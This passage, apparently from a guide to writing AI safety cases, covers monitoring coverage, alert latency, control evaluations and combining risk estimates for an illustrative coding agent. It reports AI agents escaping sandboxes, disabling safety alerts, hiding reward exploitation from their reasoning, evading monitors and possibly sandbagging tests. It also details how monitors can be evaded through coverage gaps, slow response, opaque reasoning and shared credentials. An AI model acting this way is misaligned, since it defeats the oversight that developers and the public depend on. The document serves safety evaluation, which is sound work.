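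False alarms don't appear in the product, but they affect it through the people who read the alerts. With 1,000,000 sessions a year, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms alongside 90 real ones. Reviewers would get 40 alerts per working day, which would take ten hours to read at 15 minutes each. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real, and somebody who has dismissed the last hundred will probably read the next one quickly. This is why a monitor that flags every session is useless despite its perfect recall. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would get about four alerts a day, which is manageable. For comparison, people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week from its monitoring of coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*.

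The calculation also holds only if harmful attempts are no more common in unwatched sessions than in watched ones. At 99.9% coverage, the company has 1,000 unwatched sessions a year, and if the attempts are spread evenly, one happens in an unwatched session every ten years. But a dishonest engineer who knows which tool the monitor misses will use it. If 20 of the 100 attempts happen in those 1,000 sessions, the monitor covers only 80% of the attempts and stops 68% of them. The author therefore has to explain why nobody, including the agent, can choose to work unwatched.

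### Finding the unwatched activity

To measure the monitor's coverage, the company compares the number of sessions in the monitor's log with the total on the servers that run the model. Every session uses those servers, while the log omits any session the monitor missed. Scaled up to a year, a trial gives 1,000,000 sessions on the servers and 900,000 in the log. Scheduled overnight jobs account for 70,000 of the missing sessions, and an old version of the command-line tool accounts for 29,000. The monitor crashed or timed out in the other 1,000. When the company routes the overnight jobs and the old tool through the monitor, coverage rises from 90% to 99.9%.

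A central register of jobs makes this count easier. OpenAI has one in Control Room, a service that gives every research job an ID. Raj describes how the servers check this ID with Control Room whenever the job requests output from a model. OpenAI built the service to stop jobs, but its register could also supply the total for a coverage figure.

The author then sorts the activity into training, evaluation, internal use and external use, and divides each category into work with and without tools. If a category is left out, an incident can go unmonitored for misalignment, as happened at OpenAI. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and did not monitor every run with tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that no misalignment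 monitors were running on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI widened its coverage in several steps between August and November.

| Activity | Before July 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Frontier runs were a main focus, but OpenAI did not watch every run with tools. | Every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
| Evaluation | OpenAI did not watch every evaluation with tools, and missed the one behind the break-in. | Every evaluation of models in that class |
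| Internal use | A main focus, including coding agents | All internal use of frontier models with tools |
| External use | Not a main focus | All use of Astra with tools, and most settings for frontier models |

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring covers most workloads for models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model. A reviewer should ask which workloads are missing and whether the omission was deliberate.

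Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. That figure doesn't include evaluations, which is where the July agents were running. A safety case should therefore always state what a coverage percentage is a percentage of. The invented company's 1,000,000 sessions likewise exclude the red team's 300 escape attempts with the helpful-only agent, which need a monitor at least as much as the engineers' daily work does.

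Monitoring of sessions without tools can usually wait, because a model that can't run commands can't delete a database. But the model can still write malware for an engineer to copy, so the company has to include these sessions in the inventory.

A monitor can also receive all of a model's actions and still miss their combined effect. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. The invented company should therefore count a session as covered only if the monitor can read it as a whole, including the reasoning and the results of commands.

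Finally, the monitor has to work, and the agent must be unable to weaken or disable it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and disabled alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. The coding agent's permissions must therefore exclude the monitor's code, settings and alert rules, and the containment author has to add all three to the map.

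### From detectors to people

OpenAI's rebuilt monitor works in stages, so that it spends little computing on ordinary activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives a detailed account of the stages:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that they don't flag.
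2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the available history of the agent's work and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
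4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs, system records and earlier incidents, then decides whether to alert a person.
5. Human responders check the evidence and contain the incident. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically before anybody has read them.

The fourth step is valuable because the agent doesn't write the network logs. The agent may describe its work misleadingly, but if the logs show a connection to an outside address, the investigator has a reason to doubt the description.

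A harmful event has to pass every stage before it reaches a person, so the monitor's overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. At the invented company, the detector passes on 97% of harmful events, the reviewer model flags 96% of those, and the investigating agent escalates 97% of the flagged events, which gives the 90% in the calculation above. A later stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an event that an earlier stage dropped. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to accept many false alarms at the first stage. For frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer model checks everything directly, without the probes.

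The 5% random sample catches few of the events that the probes miss. If the probes missed ten attempts in a year, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the sample included none of them. The sample is better at revealing a common failure, such as a whole category of misbehaviour that the probes never flag. Diario TI gives a similar reason for the sample, saying that OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

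### Thirty minutes, and when they start

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This is a good rule for a safety case because it calls for a pause when the teams are uncertain, without requiring proof of harm. By the end of October, high-priority alerts typically reached people within 15 minutes of the initial alert.

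The first 30 minutes begin when the system surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. In training runs and Codex traffic, the reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. An agent built for long tasks may do a lot within one turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With 30-minute checks, if an agent acts just after one and both August limits are used in full, about 90 minutes pass before the pause.

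Ninety minutes is quick enough to catch a hidden flaw in a product that ships next week, but much too slow for a leaked password or a deleted database. The company's figure of 95% timely response can therefore hold only if no more than 5 of the 100 attempts cause harm this quickly. Preventing such harm requires a check before the action, or containment that makes the action impossible. IT Brief Australia, reporting on OpenAI's coding monitor, says lower latency could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

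For code, the company can delay harmful changes instead of speeding up the monitor. OpenAI's review of its coding agents arrives about 30 minutes later, and Help Net Security points out that a change can be merged before its risk score appears. The invented company blocks each merge until the monitor has reviewed the session. Engineers will dislike the delay, and somebody senior will need to defend it when a deadline is close.

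The alert also has to reach the right person. On some outside deployments, OpenAI's system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can send alerts to their own security teams, but the system doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. This arrangement is reasonable if the agent is acting against the user's wishes. But if an engineer has asked for malware, an alert that goes only to that engineer is useless, so the invented company also sends every alert to its security team.

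OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. If a session of the coding agent costs $1 to run, monitoring would add about 20 cents, or $200,000 a year. That is less than the cost of one serious incident, but a company with thin margins might be tempted to monitor only some of its sessions. If it does, it has to lower its coverage figure accordingly.

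### How anyone knows the recall

Recall is the hardest figure to measure because nobody has a list of the harmful events the monitor missed. One method is to compare the monitor's flags with employee reports. In its first five months, OpenAI's coding monitor watched tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others, according to IT Brief Australia. Employees report only what they happen to notice, so the comparison suggests high recall for obvious misbehaviour but can't show how often subtler harm escapes both employees and the monitor.

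Another way to test a monitor's coverage is to have an agent misbehave on purpose. OpenAI's latest coding monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to the company's code, but OpenAI called the test "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways" (quoted in miclchen, *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*).

The invented company plants 200 harmful sessions among the real ones, and the monitor flags 180. Estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%. At the lower end, the monitor stops 81% of harmful events instead of 85%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not make the planted sessions more realistic. If the team that built the monitor also wrote those sessions, the estimate is probably too high. The company should report recall separately for each of the five harms on its list, because a monitor with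 an average recall of 90% could catch every careless deletion but only half of the hidden flaws.

### A replay and a live incident

OpenAI also tested its new monitor on the records of the July incident. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes its staff could then have stopped the agents before they reached any outside service. This is plausible, since 30 hours is enough time for even a slow response. The replay is good evidence that the missing coverage mattered in July.

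The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what had happened when it expanded the system, so the replay didn't test the system on an unfamiliar incident. The replay also covered only one incident, and even if July's incident had been drawn at random from all possible incidents, detecting it would rule out only a recall below about 5%, at 95% confidence. The replay didn't test how agents would react to the monitor, or whether a responder at night would stop an expensive run. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

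Replays that run the model again have a different weakness, which is that the model doesn't always repeat the same misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because testers can't reconstruct the situation perfectly. If a rerun raises no alert, the model may simply not have tried to misbehave. OpenAI used this kind of replay to test the safeguards for its long-task model, putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The invented company can use both kinds of replay as regression tests, which check that a change to the monitor hasn't broken something that worked before.

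The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because it was live and unplanned. IT之家 reports that it happened on 20 September and that the misconfiguration was in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. This shows that the monitor can detect a real breach in an environment its builders believed to be isolated, but one detection can't establish its recall rate.

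The monitor covered the activity and caught it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI attributed the delay to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert fell under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run about two hours earlier. With a delay that long, detection would not have prevented any harm that takes less than two hours. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October.

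Control Room addresses the technical part of this failure. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the servers stop sending it model output within 35 seconds, regardless of what the job's own code does. If Control Room itself is unavailable, the servers reject every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying process may keep running without the model. A script the agent has already started could therefore finish. The 35 seconds begin only after the decision, so Control Room does not address the confusion. The invented company holds unannounced drills, some at weekends, and measures the time from a planted harmful step to the actual stop. It reports the slowest responses as well as the average, because an average of 20 minutes may include a Sunday alert that nobody answered until Monday.

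### When the reasoning stops helping

The company measured its recall with a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, so the figure may stop being accurate if the reasoning stops revealing what the agent is doing. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Its companion paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and warned that changes in training methods, data or scale might weaken this property.

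Training can make a model harder to monitor when a grader sees its reasoning. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce whatever scores well, so a model penalized for writing that it intends to cheat can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while hiding this from their written reasoning.

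OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning directly. In May 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. A new automated check had found the mistake. Staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* welcomes OpenAI's openness and asks whether companies will learn to prevent such mistakes reliably before they affect several frontier models. In a safety case, a policy against grading the reasoning is therefore not enough evidence that nobody did it, and the author should ask for the result of a check on the actual training runs.

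The monitor itself can create the same pressure if its flags feed back into training. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore keeps the sample in the run and leaves its reward unchanged. The model may then be rewarded for the behaviour that the monitor caught, so the developer has to remove the incentive in another way, for example by fixing the task or having the grader penalise the exploit itself. OpenAI's September guidelines include both methods, according to The Indian Express.

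Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next without an accident of this kind. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack reports that AISI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and the company's alignment tests suggest that the model breaks security restrictions less often than Sol.

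Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which some reasoning steps are not in natural language, so a monitor that reads text can't follow them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the first report of this had caused undue alarm. The dispute is about how far the design departs from reasoning in natural language. A safety case doesn't need to resolve it if it measures the monitor's recall on the model itself.

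Lower monitorability makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be, but the number of flags also depends on the monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches. If recall had fallen from 90% to 45%, the flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that recall fell that far, but the flag count supports the alignment claim only if someone has measured recall separately for each model.

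The invented company can measure how much it depends on the agent's written reasoning. It runs the monitor again on the 200 planted sessions with the reasoning removed, and recall drops from 90% to 60%. With coverage and response unchanged, the monitor now stops

0.999 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57

or about 57% of harmful events. The module names the model version and training method behind the 90% figure, and the figure lapses when either changes. Until the company has repeated the test on a new version, it uses 57%, which leaves 43 attempts a year to the other safeguards instead of 15. Even this lower figure is provisional, because a new version may also be better at making its actions look innocent.

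## Control evaluation

This module has to show that harm stays within the tolerated level even if the model works against its safeguards. For the coding agent, that means fewer than 1 harmful attempt in 100 may end in a serious incident. The monitor can't achieve this alone, because even on the company's better estimate, 15 attempts in 100 get past it. Some of those 15 will fail anyway, for example because an engineer rejects a bad change or the agent lacks a permission it needs, and the control evaluation measures how many do.

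### Where the argument comes from

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from a scheming model into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Balesni and colleagues use their "Harm Control" argument to put a limit on the last factor, arguing that the safeguards would prevent the outcome even if the model deliberately tried to subvert them. An inability argument can limit the same factor, but must do so with the safeguards switched off. Balesni and colleagues didn't want a case to rest mainly on the middle factor, because there was little agreement on how to argue that a model is aligned.

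One of the outlines that Anthropic published in 2024 applies the same logic to two factors, the probability that the model is misaligned and the probability of catastrophe if it is. The developer accepts that the model may be hostile and limits only the second probability. The safety case would conclude, roughly, that the model can't have more than an X% chance of doing serious harm without also having more than a Y% chance of being flagged by the monitor. Anthropic left X and Y blank and thought that none of its outlines fully succeeded. It also foresaw that a developer might have to delay a model because the tests were unconvincing, even with almost no evidence that the model was a threat. Such a delay would be commercially awkward, but it follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer.

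Both documents are about models with aims of their own. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes a similar argument about human users, claiming that a model with its safeguards on doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The invented company needs both kinds of argument because the 100 attempts a year it assumes include some by dishonest engineers. So in some trials, a red-team member has to play the user.

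Balesni and colleagues also suggest dividing the work between a blue team, a red team and a judge. The blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they suffice. The red team names a way they could fail and proposes a test. The judge decides whether that failure would be serious enough to undermine the case and whether the test is fair. If the judge accepts the proposal, the red team runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team has to change them before the next round. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts, and it can reopen after deployment. Balesni and colleagues note that the process had not been tried much in practice.

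### What replays and escape tests leave out

A red team knows the monitor is there and plans accordingly, unlike the recorded agents in OpenAI's replay of the July incident. Some of OpenAI's other tests come closer to a control evaluation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company also simulated incidents in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable the monitoring. These simulations still test only one safeguard. An agent can evade the monitor but fail because an engineer rejects its change, or it can trigger an alert but finish before anybody responds.

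The 300 escape attempts in the containment module tested only for exits from the sandbox, so they missed any harm done through code that an engineer accepts. OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient together. In a control evaluation, the red team may use any route to cause harm, and the company counts the harm that results.

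### Two hundred trials

The invented company's red team runs 200 trials with every safeguard on. Each begins with an ordinary piece of engineering work, during which the red team tries to cause one of the five harms on the company's list. In 4 trials it causes what would have been a serious incident. The agent never leaves its sandbox, so all four harms pass through permitted channels. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

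The estimated success rate is 4/200, or 2%. The upper 95% bound is the rate *p* at which a red team would have only a 5% chance of four or fewer successes:

Σ (from *k* = 0 to 4) C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*) = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.045

With 100 attempts a year, the company should expect

100 × 2% = 2 serious incidents a year, and up to 100 × 4.5% = 4.5

The top claim requires a rate below 1%, so this result doesn't support it. The red team may have been lucky, since a true rate of 1% would produce four or more harmful outcomes in about 14% of such tests. But the company has to show that the rate is below 1%, and 200 trials were too few to do that, because even with no harmful outcomes the upper bound would have been about 1.5%. With four, the company would have needed a little over 900 trials to get the bound below 1%.

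The developer can strengthen the safeguards and run a new round of evaluation, as long as it reports both rounds. It can also limit use to about 220,000 sessions a year, which at a 4.5% success rate would keep the expected number of incidents at one a year. Lowering the assumed attempt rate would be easier than either, but reviewers should be suspicious of that change because the rate is already the least supported number in the case.

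### The setting of the test

The 4.5% figure accounts only for chance variation in the trial results. To apply it to a year of real use, the company also has to show that the trials resembled that use.

The company draws the 200 pieces of work at random from recent sessions, and the usual engineers review the results without knowing which changes come from the red team. This procedure is fairly good evidence that the test is realistic. Anthropic's outline went further and proposed testing whether the model could tell a trial from real use, with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Anthropic doubted this proposal because a classifier may pick up an accidental difference that the model would never exploit. Asking the model without any such training, however, may understate what it can notice.

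How much it matters whether the model recognises the test depends on who decides to attack. If the test checks whether the model will take a tempting opportunity, a model that recognises the test can behave well. At the invented company, people have already decided to attack, so it matters less whether the agent notices. The engineers and security staff still mustn't notice, because they would be more careful than usual.

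The premise would fail if the agent were put to a new use. If engineers start using it to move customer databases next month, for example, none of the 200 trials will cover that work. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) therefore requires either a conservative extrapolation from test to deployment, which allows for changed conditions and an adversary that adapts, or a safety margin wide enough to cover both. Anthropic's outline deals with new uses by restricting the model to approved ones, which Anthropic acknowledges could reduce revenue and block some very beneficial deployments.

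### The strength of the red team

A red team's failures are evidence about the model only if the red team is at least as good at getting round the safeguards as the model would be. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is this good, though they gave reasons to find it plausible for the models of 2024. A red team can read the company's security documents and use tools that the model lacks. It can also learn from failed attempts, whereas a deployed model will often be caught on its first.

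*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes control evaluations in which a human red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario. This seems the best arrangement for a coding agent, because people who can direct the agent should attack at least as well as the agent would alone. They may do worse if the agent deliberately underperforms when it plays the attacker, so someone has to read the transcripts of failed attacks to check for this.

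The company can partly measure the red team's strength by comparing its results with the agent's. In the capability module, the agent alone reached the copied signing server in 6 of 50 tries. The red team, working with the agent, reached it in 30 of 50 (illustrative). This supports the premise for breaking into servers but provides little evidence about planting subtle flaws in code, so the company has to repeat the comparison for each harm on its list.

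Anthropic has made such a comparison for its safeguards against misuse. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company tested an automated red-teaming system against the bug bounties it ran between April and September, which reward outsiders for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and Anthropic declared it met in October. This is useful evidence that an internal red team can be as strong as hundreds of outsiders, but it doesn't show that the system is as strong as Anthropic's next model.

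A capable red team may also not try hard. If its members own shares in the company, a serious finding that delays the release costs them money. Balesni and colleagues suggest basing part of the red team's pay on the flaws it finds and including outsiders who gain nothing from the release. They say that getting these incentives right is an open problem.

### The safeguards in use

The trials must use the same safeguards as the real sessions. For the technical safeguards, the company can compare versions and settings automatically every day and suspend use of the 4.5% figure if the monitor, the alert rules or the agent's permissions differ from those in the trials.

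Human reviewers' performance can change even when the system's settings stay the same. Balesni and colleagues warn that reviewers become less vigilant during routine work and long periods without incidents, and recommend regular simulated attacks to keep them alert and reveal any decline. If the company ran its 200 trials in the month after a well-publicised break-in, its engineers were probably at their most careful, and the result may overstate how well they would perform during the rest of the year.

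A safeguard can also match its specification and still be weaker than its builders think. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the monitoring system as it was in July 2026 and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

Some uses of a model may not be monitored. In October 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A control result doesn't apply to unmonitored uses or to a stolen copy of the model.

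### The count of harmful outcomes

If the company misses a harmful outcome, its safeguards look better than they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it crucial to define the undesired outcomes. The invented company does this before the first trial. Its threshold is a repair cost of $1 million, and damage in a simulation has no real repair bill, so an expert has to estimate the cost of each outcome. The expert should do this before the trials too, because knowing which figure for a leaked password would allow the release could bias the estimate.

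The red team records what it did in each trial before anyone grades it, so the count doesn't depend on a grader finding a well-hidden flaw. An automatic grader first reported three harmful outcomes, or 1.5%, with an upper bound of about 3.8%. People then read the transcripts against the red team's notes and found a fourth. Reading all 200 transcripts takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each, which is little time for a number on which the whole case depends. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty.

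A count can also be wrong because the records are incomplete. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Evaluators should therefore check that every trial that started has a transcript, including those that crashed.

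### How far one developer relies on control

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the protection from Anthropic's safeguards in words. Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind it is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. The control argument in the 2024 documents was designed for this second case.

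Anthropic therefore also claims that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its training processes and its alignment assessment. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues would have allowed such evidence only as extra support. Here the argument seems to rely on it substantially, much as the coding agent's case relies on the assumed attempt rate. The claim may fairly reflect what the company knows, but a reviewer can't compare "somewhat likely" with a limit on risk. They can compare 4.5%, which exceeds the limit here.

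Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

### A stronger or differently motivated model

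The main objection to control evaluations is that a red team may not represent the model, either because the model is more capable or because it has different goals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says the argument becomes substantially harder to maintain once models exceed human level in software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems meant to constrain them. Balesni and colleagues were unsure whether any red team could be strong enough for a sufficiently capable model.

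The problem with motives remains even if the red team is stronger. At the invented company, the red team attacks during whatever tasks it is given, but a patient agent could behave well for months and act only where its chances were best. If all four harmful outcomes had come from the 40 trials that involved login code, the success rate there would be 10%, and 100 attempts on such code would cause 10 incidents a year instead of 2. An agent might also spread its damage over many sessions so that no single session counted as a serious incident.

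Defenders of the argument reply with conservative assumptions. The company gives the red team more knowledge and more tries than the agent would have, and plans with the 4.5% instead of the 2%. It sorts the trials by type of work beforehand and runs enough of each type to get a meaningful rate. It then applies the worst type's rate to all attempts. Some trials run for several weeks so that small damage can add up.

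They also tie the result's expiry to the agent's capability. The red team reached the copied signing server in 60% of tries and the agent in 12%, so the company might decide that the control result lapses once a new version of the agent reaches the server in 40% of tries. The gap between 40% and 60% leaves time to react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a rising risk and change the deployment, and calls that figure an arbitrary placeholder. The invented company should measure how long its last change to the safeguards took.

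This is a reasonable answer for incidents that cost $1 million and for models that improve gradually. It is weaker if capability jumps, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range, because a new version could go from 12% to well past the red team's level in one step. In that case, the company has to test each version before the engineers get it. The expiry date also depends on a capability test that the agent could fail on purpose, and on a good measure of skill at defeating safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI still listed "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category for which it was developing threat models and evaluations. A company without a good measure of this skill can use a calendar date instead, which should be early enough to allow for the fastest plausible progress.

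## Combining the modules

The invented company now has an escape rate from its containment tests, a stopping rate for its monitor and a success rate from its control evaluation. The top claim allows fewer than one serious incident a year, so the company has to turn these three results into one annual figure. (All numbers about the company remain illustrative.)

### Adding up the example

Harm can come about along two paths. On the first, the agent escapes from its sandbox and nobody stops it. The 300 failed escape attempts left room for an escape rate of about 1%, which means one escape a year if all 100 assumed attempts go this way. The monitor stops about 85% of harmful events. If it fails independently of the sandbox, the number of unstopped escapes is

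1 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.15 a year

If the fault that lets the agent out also disables the monitor, the number is 1.

On the second path, the agent or a dishonest engineer does harm through permitted channels, such as code that a reviewer accepts. The estimate from the control evaluation is 2 such incidents a year, and up to about 4.5. Multiplying these figures by 0.15 as well would count the monitor's effect twice, because the monitor was running during the control trials.

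| Incidents through permitted channels | Unstopped escapes | Total a year | Share of planned use at which the total falls to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (best estimate) | 0.15 (separate failures) | 2.15 | 47% |
| 2 (best estimate) | 1 (shared fault) | 3 | 33% |
| 4.5 (upper bound) | 0.15 (separate failures) | 4.65 | 22% |
| 4.5 (upper bound) | 1 (shared fault) | 5.5 | 18% |

The top claim fails at full scale in every row. If we use the upper figures, it would hold only below about 18% of planned use, or roughly 180,000 sessions a year.

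The sum is a conservative estimate because it assumes that every one of the 100 attempts uses both paths. The red team was also free to escape during the control trials, so the 4.5 may already include some of the risk from escapes. If each attempt took only one path, the total could not exceed 4.5. The company keeps the higher figure because the control trials weren't designed to measure escapes, and the claim fails with either figure.

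For now, it makes little difference whether the two safeguards fail independently, since most incidents come through permitted channels. That changes if the company improves its code review until permitted channels account for at most 0.5 incidents a year. The total is then 0.65 if the safeguards fail independently and 1.5 if they share a fault, so the top claim depends entirely on their independence.

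Adding the two upper bounds also lowers the confidence in the result. The method behind each bound gives too low a figure up to 5% of the time, so at least one of the two may be too low up to 10% of the time. The total of 5.5 is therefore guaranteed only at 90% confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the same rule for arguments, where the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims it needs. To guarantee the total at 95% confidence, the company can compute each bound at 97.5%. The bounds then rise to about 1.2 and 5.0, and the claim holds only below 16% of planned use.

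None of this covers the assumed attempt rate, which multiplies everything in the table. The figure of 0.15 also relies on the best estimate of the monitor's recall, and would be 0.19 at the lower end of the interval for recall.

### One fault, several safeguards

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between full independence and a fault that always defeats both. Suppose that one escape in ten involves a fault that also blinds the monitor. The number of unstopped escapes is then

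0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.15 ≈ 0.24 a year

This is more than 1.5 times 0.15, even though nine in ten escapes still meet an independent monitor. The author therefore has to look for common-cause failures, and can't assume the safeguards are independent just because different teams built them.

The invented company built its monitor from the same model family as the agent. If the agent writes a flaw without recognising it, the monitor may miss it for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as capability rises, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A company that upgrades its agent and monitor together may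 therefore get a monitor that is more capable but less independent of the agent.

Adding a second monitor may help less than expected because both monitors may miss the same events. Two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful events together miss 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they catch exactly the same events. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by checking how often three copies of a model all misjudged the same teammate. The copies failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some teammates were hard for any model to read. After accounting for this difficulty and the model's accuracy, joint errors were still 1.66 times as common as expected for Claude Opus 5.5, while two smaller models showed no such excess. Combining different models removes the joint errors specific to one model, but not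 those caused by cases that are hard for all of them.

The company can collect flaws that the agent introduced by accident and missed when asked to check its own work, and test the monitor on those, since it can't take a correlation figure for code monitoring from a card game. If the monitor catches 90% of the flaws that people planted but only 60% of these, then 60% is the right figure for the agent's blunders.

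Sharing a contractor can also cause common failures. If one firm runs tests for several developers, a mistake like the misconfigured environments behind Anthropic's break-ins can spoil the evidence in several safety cases at once. Matching results from three developers that use the same firm are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear. Shared credentials are a simpler example. If one administrator account controls both the sandbox hosts and the monitor's settings, an agent that steals its password can escape the sandbox and switch off the alerts.

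A new model version affects the most modules. The monitor's recall falls to a provisional level, at which it misses 43 attempts in 100 instead of 15. The company can't just replace 0.15 with 0.43 in the table, because the 1% escape rate and the 4.5% success rate also came from tests of the old version. Until the company repeats those tests, it has no valid total, even though no safeguard has broken.

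### Weakening without a fault

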